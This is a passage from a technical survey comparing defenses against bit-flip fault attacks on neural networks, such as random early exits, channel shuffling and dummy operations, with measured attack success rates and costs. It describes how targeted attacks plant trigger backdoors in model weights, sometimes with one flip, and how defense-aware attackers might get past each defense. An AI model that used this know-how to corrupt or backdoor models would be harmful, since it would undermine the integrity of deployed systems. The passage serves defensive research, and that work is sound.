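This gives 16% for c = 0.8 and 39% for c = 0.5. Random exits therefore protect best against late tampering when the early exits are good classifiers.

The choice of q involves a compromise. The table shows where the answers come from if every exit is confident.

| Exits drawn (q) | Answers from exit 1 | Answers from exits 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
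| 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% |

Drawing more exits makes tampering with late layers less useful to an attacker, but it also makes exit 1 an obvious target, and drawing all six is equivalent to using the fixed network. With fewer exits, the answers are spread more evenly, but the program more often has to return a doubtful answer because none of the drawn exits is confident.

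In a real network, shallow exits fail the threshold more often than deep ones, which shifts answers toward the later exits. Wang and colleagues chose q (3 to 5) and τ (0.80 to 0.95) for each network so that images left about evenly through all the exits and accuracy stayed high. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, small changes to either setting changed the attacks' success rates by only about two percentage points. They warn that poor settings such as q = 8 and τ = 0.7 would send most images out through the shallow exits, which would lower accuracy and let the attacker target those heavily used exits.

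### Three targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues tested Aegis on ResNet-32 and VGG-16 with quantized weights. They trained each architecture on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of larger images) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They allowed each attack 50 flips.

TBT changes weights in the final layer and designs a trigger pattern to activate them, so that the network assigns any image with the pattern to the chosen class. TA-LBF, Bai and colleagues' single-image attack, also changes only the final layer. ProFlip uses a trigger like TBT but can flip bits in any layer.

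The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over the eight networks.

| Attack | No defense | Fixed exits | Aegis | Fixed exits, defense-aware attack | Aegis, defense-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 38% | 17% | 72% | 41% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 26% | 10% | 93% | 31% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 53% | 22% | 75% | 37% |

(Binary weights mostly gave no protection in the same tests, which allowed more flips than Rakin and colleagues' targeted attacks needed on a binary ResNet-20.)

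The results for the ordinary TBT and TA-LBF attacks are weak evidence. Both flip bits only in the final layer, which most images no longer reach, so they would fail against almost any network with early exits. Two other results are weak evidence for the same reason. In a demonstration on real memory, ten flips in the final layer of a ResNet-32 gave TBT a success rate of 77.8% without Aegis and 2.0% with it. In a test with more flips, TBT and TA-LBF stayed below 13% on a VGG-16 even after 500. ProFlip, which isn't confined to the final layer, reached 58.3% with 500 flips.

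The defense-aware attacks are more informative. The attacker knows everything about Aegis except the random numbers that the program draws while it runs, and the attack's loss function includes a term for every exit:

$$L^{*} = L_{\text{final}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

Fixed exits gave almost no protection against these attacks, and TA-LBF succeeded more often with them than on the undefended networks. Aegis still reduced the average success rates by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6, compared with 4 to 8 for attacks that ignored it. Success rates varied widely between networks. Defense-aware TA-LBF succeeded on 10% of images for the ResNet-32 trained on STL-10 and on 61% for the one trained on CIFAR-10.

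An average success rate of 37% could mean that every image with the trigger fools the network in 37% of draws, or that 37% of images fool it every time. In the first case, an attacker could simply submit the image again, and five attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.63^5 \approx 90\%$$

The operator could also run the same image several times, with exits drawn at random each time. If the answers differ, some exits may be damaged, and a majority vote might recover the right answer. The extra runs would use up the time that early exits save. Intact exits sometimes disagree too, so the operator would need to know how often that normally happens.

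### Flips in the layers that all exits share

Every input passes through the layers before the first exit, whichever exit the program chooses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version of ProFlip restricted to the first three hidden layers. They conclude that it does not bypass Aegis effectively, but its average success rate was 41%, compared with 37% for the unrestricted defense-aware version, and its rate was higher on six of the eight networks.

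In the six-exit example, tampering in the first layer reaches every exit, but this does not necessarily make the success rate even higher, because the error must also push the exit toward the attacker's chosen class. Each exit applies its own weights to the features, so the same damage can make one exit predict "goose" and another "truck".

Flips in early layers also make the attack easier to notice. They lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 28 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the original ProFlip. Early layers detect edges and textures that all classes depend on, so it is hard to change them for one class alone.

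An untargeted attack doesn't have this problem. Aegis was not designed to stop such attacks, but Wang and colleagues also tested it against one, progressive bit search. The table shows how many bit flips the attack needed to reduce accuracy to chance, without and with Aegis.

| Dataset | ResNet-32 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 → 96 | 24 → 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 → 269 | 39 → 79 |
| STL-10 | 13 → 39 | 117 → 3,068 |
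| Tiny-ImageNet | 17 → 64 | 68 → 143 |

The increase ranges from 2-fold to 38-fold, with a median of about 3.4. Wang and colleagues say the results cover both ordinary and defense-aware attacks, but they give only one count for each network, so it is unclear which attack the count describes. If the search ignored the exits, it would have wasted some flips on layers that many images skip. That could explain the two very large increases, but so could a search that happened to go badly on those networks.

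An attacker who targets the shared layers would probably do better. Galil and colleagues compared sign flips in different parts of ShuffleNetV2, a compact image classifier with floating-point weights. The network lost 93.9% of its accuracy after one flip in the first two layers, but only about 1% after five flips in the last five layers. An exit attached after the second layer would have received the same corrupted features as all the others. Early exits avoid flips in late layers, but those flips did little untargeted damage in this network. CoarseHammer's random flips should also affect every exit if they hit an early layer.

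The shared part can be very small, so protecting it by other means takes few resources. In the usual ResNet-32 for small images, the first layer has only 432 weights. Keeping them in the processor's own memory would take almost no space, though the attacker could still attack the second or third layer, which most exits also depend on.

### Accuracy, size and speed

Aegis lowered clean accuracy by 0.28 to 1.96 percentage points across the eight networks, with an average of 1.2 points. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) also reports a 1.2-point loss for Aegis. Surprisingly, fixed exits lost more, 2.0 points on average. A likely reason is that any shallow exit in a fixed network can stop an image with a confident mistake, while Aegis skips most of these exits in any one run. The extra training on damaged features may also have helped Aegis.

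The exits take up a similar amount of memory in small and large networks, so they enlarge small networks by a much greater proportion. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-16 grew by 13%, from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, while the ResNet-32 grew from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. Exits therefore make up more than two thirds of the defended ResNet-32, and an attacker can flip bits in their weights too.

Aegis saves time on average because most images skip part of the network. On two small computers, a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, average inference time was 46% to 59% of the original. The worst case is slower than the original, because an image that gets no confident prediction before the final layer passes through the whole network and the candidate exits along the way.

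Random exits also conflict with compilers that turn a network into a standalone program, because these compilers need the sequence of operations in advance and Aegis changes it for each input. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack that flips bits in such a program's instructions instead of the weights and needs only 1.4 flips on average. Aegis is designed to protect weights, so it doesn't defend against this attack.

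### Later tests and stronger attacks

The main independent test of Aegis is a student project at the University of Toronto. Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, trained its exits on MNIST's handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than the datasets in the original tests. Most of the images left through the early exits, especially in ResNet-32, rather than evenly through all the exits as before.

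This is to be expected from the six-exit example, where half of the answers come from exit 1 when nearly every exit is confident, even though the program draws its candidates evenly. The even distribution that Wang and colleagues measured depends on shallow exits having low confidence often enough, a dependence that Saragih and colleagues call a "fragile balancing act". An attacker who knows that the network will mostly receive easy images could concentrate on the early exits. An operator could respond by raising the threshold or drawing fewer candidates, but would have to readjust whenever the inputs changed.

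Saragih and colleagues also compared training the exits on damaged features with a simpler method, which trains them on rotated, shifted, blurred and partly erased images. The table shows ProFlip's success rate after 50 flips. All the exits were trained on MNIST.

| Base network | No extra training | Damaged features | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, trained on MNIST | 34.9% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
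| VGG-16, trained on MNIST | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32, trained on CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

Training on altered images gave a lower attack success rate than training on damaged features in all four networks. The difference is large only in the first row, and the rate can't fall much below 10% if the count includes images that already belong to the chosen class, which is one of ten. The attack ignored the defense, so these tests don't show which training would help more against an attacker who takes the defense into account. Training on altered images also made the networks much more accurate on distorted digits, whereas training on damaged features lowered that accuracy in three of the four networks. On this evidence, altered images are at least worth trying first.

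Attacks have also become more efficient since 2023. Wang and colleagues gave their defense-aware attacker 50 flips for a VGG-16 with about 15 exits, or roughly three per exit. Li (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, reports an attack that plants a response to a trigger in a quantized network with one flip. It succeeds 98.9% of the time on average, with no average loss of accuracy. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, do the same in full-precision networks. If one flip per exit were enough, an attacker could corrupt all the exits of the VGG-16 with about 15 flips, and choosing exits at random would no longer help. But the same trigger would have to work at every exit, which is harder than making it work at one, and nobody appears to have tried this against Aegis.

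Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that alter a network's inputs rather than its weights. In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, they argue that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of multi-exit networks because the attacks always aimed at a fixed set of exits. Their test, which treats the choice of exits as a game between attacker and defender, measured robustness 13.52% lower than earlier methods did. The defense-aware attacks on Aegis have a similar limitation because their loss function always weights every exit equally. An attacker with few flips might do better by ignoring some exits and thoroughly corrupting the others.

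The same approach suggests an improvement to the defense. Xu and colleagues choose the exits by finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating. Suppose a network has two exits and the attacker can corrupt only one. Corrupting exit A fools 80% of the images that leave there, while corrupting exit B fools 40%. If the program uses both equally often, the attacker chooses A and succeeds 40% of the time. If it uses A a third of the time and B two thirds, either choice gives the attacker only

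$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 80\% = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 40\% \approx 27\%$$

Aegis aims for an even spread across exits, which is therefore best only if all exits are equally hard to corrupt. A designer would have to measure how hard each exit is to corrupt and weigh that against its accuracy.

### Exits in transformers

Early exits are a well-known way to speed up transformers, but no published work seems to have tested whether choosing exits at random defends transformers against bit flips. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that earlier defenses focus on convolutional image classifiers or untargeted attacks, and that none is designed for targeted attacks on agents built from language models.

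Some exit rules for language models might resist flips better than a single confidence score. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes rules that stop only when several exits give consistent predictions or when enough of them vote for the same class. An attacker would have to corrupt several exits in the same way. So far these rules have been used to save time, and their value against flips would depend on how many of the agreeing exits share the damaged layers.

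Random exits are less attractive for generating text than for classifying images, because an image classifier makes one draw per answer, while a language model would make one per token. If tampering affected 5% of draws, as in the six-exit example, a 100-token reply would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one affected token. A single wrong token may be harmless in an essay, but it could change a command that an agent is about to run.

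The exits are also harder to build because each one has to score every token in the vocabulary, which takes a large weight matrix. Sharing one matrix among all the exits would save memory, but it would give the attacker a single target that every answer passes through.

Looped language models, which run the same layers several times, offer even less protection. They can stop after any pass, but every pass uses the same weights, so stopping early doesn't avoid a flipped weight. They also show that a confidence threshold can be unreliable. In *LEV* (2026), the accuracy of a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters on questions it answered after one pass fell from 94.8% on the calibration data to 78.9% on other data, while its confidence stayed almost the same.

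## Random dummy operations and moving weights in memory

Random exits change which layers produce an answer, but every weight stays in the same place in memory, where an attacker expects to find it. If the program keeps rearranging the weights, the targeted locations hold other weights by the time the flips occur, and the attack should do little more harm than random flips.

The design of *HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is based on how much more damage chosen bit flips do than random ones. Ten chosen flips reduced an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% accuracy to chance, while random flips barely affected it in 20 repetitions.

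### Shuffling channels

HammerDodger changes the order of a layer's channels and reorders the next layer's inputs to match. If P is a matrix that reorders channels and f is an activation function that treats each channel separately, then

$$W_2\, f(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\, f(P W_1 x)$$

Suppose two neurons output 5 and 6, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.5 and 4 and adds the results to get 26.5. After the swap, the neurons output 6 and 5 and the weights are 4 and 0.5, so the sum is still 26.5. The network needs no retraining and loses no accuracy.

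A normalization layer has four parameters per channel, and all four have to move with the channel. Where a shortcut connection adds one layer's output to another's, both layers need the same channel order. The first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs stay in their original order because they correspond to image colors and class labels.

The program loads the weights in shuffled order, so their original order never appears in memory, and reshuffles them every second. Gongye and colleagues assume an attacker who can find the chosen bits immediately after each shuffle but needs dozens of seconds to prepare a flip.

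| Network | Time per shuffle | Images per second, before → after | Time to reload from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 ms | 2,370 → 2,351 | 26 ms |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 4.7 ms | 1,641 → 1,628 | 37 ms |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 14.4 ms | 86.3 → 85.1 | 210 ms |

The slowdown is at most 1.4%, but shuffling before every image would more than double the 11.6 milliseconds that ResNet-18 takes per image.

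### What a misdirected flip still hits

A layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but that number overstates the attacker's difficulty because a single flip succeeds whenever its target weight is in its old place, whatever the order of the rest. With 64 input and 64 output channels, both shuffled, this happens on average once in 4,096 shuffles. A planned sequence of a dozen flips will still almost never work as intended.

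Flips that miss their target still differ from uniformly random flips. Reordering channels moves whole weights within a layer, so a flip planned for the top bit of one weight hits the top bit of another weight in the same layer. Progressive bit search chooses mostly top bits, and in an 8-bit weight, the squared change from a top-bit flip is six times the average over all eight bits. The attacker also still chooses the layer, and layers differ greatly in sensitivity.

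Gongye and colleagues' tests include this effect because they applied 20 sets of planned flips to networks shuffled in 4,000 ways. Average accuracy stayed high, but the gap between the best and worst cases was large, which they attribute to some flips still landing on vulnerable bits by chance.

HammerDodger therefore also has a monitor, which stores 20 images and the class scores that the intact network gave them. After each batch of inputs, it runs one of these images through the network, measures how far the scores have moved from the stored ones, and averages the last 20 measurements. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program reloads the network from disk.

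With a low enough threshold, all three networks kept essentially their original accuracy. But on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, reloading became likely after only one to three flips, whereas 100 uniformly random flips lowered the accuracy of Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-18 by less than a percentage point. Either the misdirected flips are more harmful than random ones or the threshold is stricter than needed to preserve accuracy. In both cases, reloading accounts for part of the result, and shuffling alone would protect less well. Shuffling also can't repair a damaged weight, because the weight moves with its channel.

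All these flips were untargeted. A targeted attack on the last layer might be less affected by shuffling, because that layer's outputs keep their order. A flip planned for one class's weights still hits that class's weights, though it affects a different feature.

### Dummy layers and dummy neurons

ObfusBFA, by Yan and colleagues, inserts dummy operations between the weights without changing their order. It ranks each layer's weights by gradient to find the most vulnerable positions, then adds the operations before these weights and, with a lower probability, elsewhere.

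The weights and bias of a dummy neuron are all zero, so it always outputs zero. The next layer gets an extra input to receive that output. A dummy layer goes after an activation function and multiplies its input by the identity matrix, which leaves every value the same. In a convolutional network, the dummy layer is a 1×1 convolution that copies each channel unchanged.

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, have three one-byte weights each. The table shows where the weights are stored before and after the program inserts a dummy neuron in front of B.

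| Bytes | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A | B | C | next layer |
| After | A | dummy | B | C |

A flip planned for B now hits the dummy. If the dummy's weight in the next layer is also zero, the flip has no effect because the network multiplies the dummy's output by zero. A flip planned for C hits the same bit of a weight in B.

After choosing the insertions, ObfusBFA reruns its vulnerability search and rejects the new layout if any vulnerable weight is at a position from the original list. HammerDodger has no such check. ObfusBFA's check covers only the weights its own search ranks highest, so a different search might find an overlap it missed.

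Dummy layers can introduce a weakness that dummy neurons don't. If the program stores an identity matrix as 8-bit weights, each 1 is stored as 127. Flipping its top bit gives −1, which represents about −0.008 and nearly erases the channel. Flipping the top bit of a zero subtracts one whole channel from another. For 512 channels, the matrix has 262,144 entries. A top-bit flip in an ordinary layer usually changes one term in a sum of hundreds, so the added weights may be more sensitive than the ones they are meant to protect.

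Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new layout about every ten minutes, which takes a few seconds. Running several copies of the network and updating them in turn keeps the service available. They report that ObfusBFA preserved accuracy across several datasets and architectures and greatly reduced the success of attacks, even when the attacker could flip more bits. ObfusBFA added little time and storage.

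ObfusBFA also inserts dummy operations into program code, which Aegis leaves unprotected. To test how fragile this code is, Yan and colleagues reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library while running ResNet-50. Only 85 reversals lowered accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. ObfusBFA does not classify bits as critical if flipping them only causes a crash, so it gives them the lower level of protection.

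### Speed and secrecy

The two designs assume different limits on the attacker. HammerDodger assumes that the attacker can see the new order immediately, and relies on changing it again before the attacker is ready to flip a bit. ObfusBFA keeps each layout for ten minutes, on the assumption that flipping bits takes hours. It also assumes that the attacker knows the method and the original network, but not the random choices or the modified network.

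Rakin and colleagues and Velčický and colleagues cite Rowhammer rates ranging from about one flip an hour to one every three seconds. At the faster rate, an attacker could make nearly 190 flips in ten minutes, so ObfusBFA's schedule would be too slow if the layout were not secret. Anyone who learned the layout could search the modified network and attack it before the next change.

*DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues, 2024) tested how often a network has to reshuffle. It protects networks on FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that several cloud customers can share. The faults disturb weights as they travel from memory to the chip, leaving the stored copies intact. The attacker can't read the weights, but learns which moments to disturb by trying many and watching the network's answers. Each round of the search compares several candidates and keeps the best.

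DeepShuffle reorders channels much as HammerDodger does, but changes only the order in which the program reads them, so it doesn't have to copy the weights. Reordering takes 2.4% to 2.8% of inference time even when the order changes for every input. The accelerator in these tests is slow, at half a second per image for ResNet-18, so the share could be larger on faster hardware.

| Order changes (ResNet-20, CIFAR-10) | Rounds needed to reach about chance |
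|---|---|
| Every inference | 193 |
| Every second inference | 93 |
| Every fifth inference | 73 |
| Never | 16 |

The trend fits the idea that a layout has to change before the attacker can learn it, but the size of the difference is surprising. The search runs 128 images to score each candidate, and even the slowest schedule changes the order about 25 times in that span, so the attacker shouldn't be able to learn any of these layouts. Some of the difference may be due to chance, and repeated runs would show how much.

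Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the shuffling and compares more candidates per round. Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 500 cut the attack on the shuffled ResNet-20 from 456 rounds to 106, but increased the inferences it needed from 1.2 million to 27 million. Across the settings they tried, the attack needed about 7 to 15 times as many inferences with shuffling as without it, but accuracy always eventually fell to about chance.

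### How harmless the remaining faults are

When the attacker can't learn the layout, the outcome depends on how well the network tolerates faults in unpredictable places. Luo and colleagues, who ended their attacks on shuffled networks after 1,000 rounds, report widely varying results.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked, fixed order | Attacked, order changed every inference |
|---|---|---|---|
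| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 12.0% (241 rounds) | 72.8% (1,000 rounds) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 11.8% (68 rounds) | 11.8% (456 rounds) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.8% | 0.5% (374 rounds) | 60.7% (1,000 rounds) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.2% (213 rounds) | 6.8% (1,000 rounds) |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.1% | 0.1% (2 rounds) | 1.9% (20 rounds) |

Shuffling protected the two larger networks fairly well, but MobileNet-V2 still failed after 20 rounds. The protection also depended on which layer was attacked. When Luo and colleagues attacked one layer of ResNet-20 at a time, shuffling kept accuracy at 60% or more after 400 rounds in the layers with many weights. For the first layer, they claim only that accuracy stayed above 20%. An attacker who can't choose the weight can therefore still do considerable damage by choosing a small early layer.

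Shuffling weakened targeted attacks more. An attack on VGG-11's "ship" class reduced accuracy on ships to 1.8% with a fixed order, but with shuffling it was still 95% after 1,000 rounds. On ResNet-20 with shuffling, accuracy on ships fell from 93% to about 70%, but overall accuracy fell almost as far, to 73%. The attack still damaged the network but could no longer single out ships, as one would expect if shuffling had made its effects random. The accelerator ran the final layer on a separate processor, out of the attacker's reach, so these results don't test the weak point that HammerDodger leaves in that layer.

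The harm from flipping a stored bit depends on the kind of value the attacker targets, because moving whole values in memory never turns one kind of bit into another.

| Planned flip | What it hits after the move | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit of an 8-bit weight | Top bit of another weight | Usually small |
| Top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight | Top exponent bit of another weight | Often serious |
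| High bit of a bias | High bit of another bias | Usually serious |

Hong and colleagues found that flipping a top exponent bit in a floating-point VGG-16 did serious damage 42% of the time. At that rate, five misdirected flips would include at least one serious hit 93% of the time. Gongye and colleagues consider floating-point networks unsuitable where security matters, and tested only 8-bit ones. Yan and colleagues say that ObfusBFA protects both types of network, but the 93% figure suggests that it should be much less effective in floating point.

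Even in 8-bit language models, where single flips are mostly harmless, random faults occasionally cause a collapse through a channel with very large activations. Shuffling doesn't change how many weights multiply that channel's activations, so a flip at an unpredictable place in the layer hits one of them as often as it would without shuffling.

CoarseHammer, which flips random bits in biases and normalization weights, needs almost no knowledge of the memory layout. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* lists HammerDodger and ObfusBFA among the defenses that don't cover this attack. CoarseHammer succeeded on a real computer even though the operating system randomizes the addresses of a program's data. The 2026 version of ObfusBFA excludes attacks that flip arbitrary bits in weights or biases from its scope, so it protects against precise attacks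 but not against all imprecise ones.

*SANAI* also relies on a secret key, but uses it to help repair flips rather than misdirect them, so the defense doesn't depend on random flips being harmless. *DNN-Defender* (2023) moves weights by swapping rows inside the memory chip, so it needs memory that supports these swaps but no change to the network.

HammerDodger's monitor may be more useful against CoarseHammer than its shuffling, because the reload it triggers removes a damaged bias, while shuffling only moves it. But the monitor averages 20 measurements, one per batch, and with batches of 128 images on ResNet-18, replacing all 20 takes about 30 seconds. A very large error would push the average past the threshold sooner, but a moderate one could go undetected for most of that time. Smaller batches would shorten the delay but require more frequent checks, which take 1.6 milliseconds each.

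## What each design costs, compared on equal terms

Headline figures from separate papers are a poor way to rank these designs. For example, Yan and colleagues report that, for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, DeepShuffle increases the number of rounds an attack needs by 571% and ObfusBFA by 160,831%. But the DeepShuffle figure matches that design's own tests, where the attacker had to find targets by trial and error, while ObfusBFA's attacker flipped stored bits chosen in advance. The networks also differed, with clean accuracies of 90.8% for DeepShuffle and 85.36% for ObfusBFA.

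Studies also differ in when they stop the attack (usually after 50 flips for Aegis, 5,000 for RA-BNN), which parameters the attacker can change, and what they assume the attacker knows about the defense.

Even within one study, which of two designs is more resistant can depend on the attack. Wang and colleagues, who designed Aegis, attacked a ResNet-32 trained on STL-10 with up to 50 bit flips. Against binary weights, TBT succeeded 72.5% of the time and ProFlip 52.4%. Against RA-BNN, which also has binary activations, TBT succeeded 29.4% of the time and ProFlip 91.2%.

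### Several designs under the same attacks

Yan and colleagues also compare four defenses against targeted attacks, using ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | TA-LBF success rate | TBT success rate | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | 100% | 94.8% | 2.26 |
| RA-BNN | 100% | 74.5% | 1.71 |
| Aegis | 6.3% | 19.9% | 1.26 |
| ObfusBFA | 1.9% | 8.11% | none |

The first three rows match Wang and colleagues' results to the last digit, so they were probably copied rather than rerun. ObfusBFA's row comes from a different ResNet-32, with a clean accuracy of 84.38% instead of 92.79%, and its TBT attack used 147 flips. Only the first three rows can therefore be compared on equal terms. The two papers share two authors, Han Qiu and Tianwei Zhang.

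Yan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that ObfusBFA moves the weights. This attacker also flips the neighbors of each planned bit, up to 11 positions on either side. The attack had little chance of working because a dummy neuron in most layers of a ResNet-32 has at least 144 weights, so inserting even one moves the target much further than 11 positions.

On average across the eight networks in Wang and colleagues' full comparison, binary weights reduced accuracy by 4.1 points, and the three attacks succeeded 81% (TBT), nearly 100% (TA-LBF) and 79% (ProFlip) of the time. The undefended networks resisted the attacks about as well, with success rates of 80%, 81% and 88%. RA-BNN reduced accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered TBT's success rate to 52%, but TA-LBF still succeeded 99% of the time.

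These results seem to contradict Rakin and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks needed four to seven times as many flips on a binary network. The limit of 50 flips may explain the difference. In one case, Wang and colleagues found that TBT needed 206 flips on an undefended network but only 50 on its binary version. TBT changes a set number of final-layer weights, and an 8-bit weight can need several flips to reach its target value, while a binary weight has only one bit. The limit would then stop the attack early on the 8-bit network but not on the binary one.

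For untargeted attacks, the widest comparison is in the 2021 version of RA-BNN, where Rakin and colleagues list six versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Flips to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, undefended | 91.71% | 20 |
| Piecewise clustering | 90.02% | 42 |
| 16 times the capacity | 93.7% | 49 |
| Weight reconstruction | 88.79% | 79 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
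| RA-BNN | 90.18% | 2,519 |

The multipliers depend on the baseline. Elsewhere in the same paper, the undefended network has 92.7% accuracy and an attack on it needs 28 flips. With that baseline, the gain from binary weights would be 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold. RA-BNN's count later fell to 1,150, which is still 13 times the count for binary weights.

*Rotated Robustness* also tests RADAR on language models, alongside rotation and rewiring. RADAR stores a short checksum for each group of 512 weights and suppresses any group whose checksum is wrong. Under random flips at a bit error rate of 0.0003, it failed in every trial on all four models tested. At that rate, about 71% of the groups contain at least one flip, so suppressing them removes much of the model. RADAR did better against a few deliberately chosen flips, but all eight models in that test still failed within 100 flips.

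Which of the two rotations is more robust also depends on the measure. On OPT-125M, Rotated Robustness withstood more chosen flips than QuaRot, but reproducing a known single-flip failure took 1,906 bit changes with Rotated Robustness, compared with 2,714 with QuaRot.

In each of these comparisons, the designers of the best-scoring method ran the experiments, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. Bai and colleagues' comparison of clustering with wider layers is less likely to have this problem, because they were promoting an attack rather than either defense.

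### Costs side by side

The next table gives storage, excluding scales, relative to an 8-bit version of the same network, and inference time relative to the undefended network. A dash means the studies of the design give no comparable figure. The last column shows whether anyone has searched for flips on the defended network or otherwise planned an attack around the defense.

| Design | Accuracy lost (points) | Storage | Inference time | Retraining | Parameters covered | Defense-aware attack |
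|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | 0–11.2 | 0.125× | – | Full | Weights | Yes |
| RA-BNN | 0.8–8.2 | 0.26–0.90× | – | Full | Weights | Yes |
| Ternary weights | – | 0.2–0.25× | Depends on the program | Usually | Weights | No |
| Lookup tables | – | 0.03× (digit classifier) | – | Full | Table entries | No |
| Piecewise clustering | 0.6–5.9 | 1× | Unchanged | Full | Weights | Yes |
| LEAN with a 1% code | Up to 0.5 | 1× | – | Ten epochs | Weights | Yes |
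| DeepNcode | 0 | 1.5–1.75× | +0.04% to +38% | No | Weights | No |
| Forget and Rewire | 0.1–2.0 | Up to 1.09× | Up to +4.5%; +51% to +759% in language models | No | Linear-layer weights | Yes |
| Rotation | About 0 | Up to 1.006× | +0.5% to +68% | No | Linear-layer weights | Yes |
| Ranger | 0 | – | +2.4% | No | Any that push activations out of range | No |
| Triplication | 0 | Over 3× | Over 3× | No | Whatever is copied | No |
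| DeepDyve | – | – | +9.1% | Checker only | All, but only detects damage | No |
| Aegis | 0.3–2.0 | 1.1–3.2× | 0.46–0.59× | Exits only | Weights | Yes |
| HammerDodger | 0 | – | Up to +1.4% | No | Weights | Partly |
| ObfusBFA | 0 | – | +6.6% | No | Weights and program code | Partly |

DeepNcode's range depends on whether the program decodes the weights for every input or once every 1,000 inputs. Its figure of zero applies to networks that keep their original weight precision. DeepDyve's figure of 9.1%, cited by Yan and colleagues, is the extra computation on CIFAR-10.

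### Smaller weights and faster inference

Binary weights take up an eighth of the space of 8-bit weights, and ternary weights stored in two bits take up a quarter. The savings are a little smaller once the scales are stored too. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, measured 29 ternary language models. Nine of them use an extra 0.125 bits per weight for scales, so 2-bit storage takes 2.125 bits per weight. Packing five weights into a byte takes 1.75 bits per weight instead of 1.6, partly because a block of 128 weights doesn't divide evenly by five.

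Smaller weights can also make a network faster when reading weights from memory limits its speed. A language model that generates text for one user reads nearly all its weights for every token and does little arithmetic with each weight. The time per token then depends mainly on the number of bits read, so a model could run up to eight times as fast with 2-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, and up to four times as fast as with 8-bit weights. When the model processes a long prompt or serves many users at once, it uses each weight it reads for many tokens. Arithmetic then takes up more of the time, and smaller weights help less unless the chip can multiply them directly.

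A program also has to unpack the weights efficiently. Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) came close to the theoretical limit in *Pushing the Envelope of LLM Inference with Ultra-Low-Bit Quantized Models*. Their 2-bit models ran up to 7 times as fast as 16-bit ones on ordinary processors and up to 6.7 times as fast on Intel graphics cards. Converting each 2-bit weight to a 32-bit float would have taken too many instructions, so they arranged the weights in memory to suit the processor's 8-bit operations.

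Less specialized programs lose some or all of this gain. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) reports that the standard approach treats ternary weights like regular floating-point numbers, which removes the speed advantage. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) explains that Microsoft's researchers therefore wrote a dedicated program, bitnet.cpp. According to *Bitnet.cpp* (2025), the program runs up to 6.25 times as fast as 16-bit inference, and a ternary model with 100 billion parameters generates 7.45 tokens per second on an Apple M2 Ultra and 1.69 on an Intel laptop processor.

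Yet Georganas, Kalamkar and colleagues ran 2-bit models up to 2.2 times as fast as bitnet.cpp did. They also found that bitnet.cpp was slower on ordinary processors than good 4-bit inference. Their program ran a 2-billion-parameter model on an Intel graphics card 1.34 times as fast as bitnet.cpp did on an Nvidia card with three times the memory bandwidth. The choice of program can therefore affect speed more than the choice between two and four bits.

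The overhead of binary networks is less well documented. Rakin and colleagues mention that these networks need less computation, but they report RA-BNN's overhead only in terms of size.

Making a format faster can also make it more fragile. The 2026 study by Georganas and colleagues introduces BITCOS, which stores one bit per weight to mark whether it is zero and a separate list of signs for only the nonzero weights. Up to 51.5% of the weights in the 29 models measured are zero, so BITCOS takes less space than packing five weights into each byte in 26 of them. Text generation was up to 1.18 times as fast on ordinary processors and up to 1.27 times as fast on graphics cards, but no faster on an 8-core processor with plenty of memory bandwidth.

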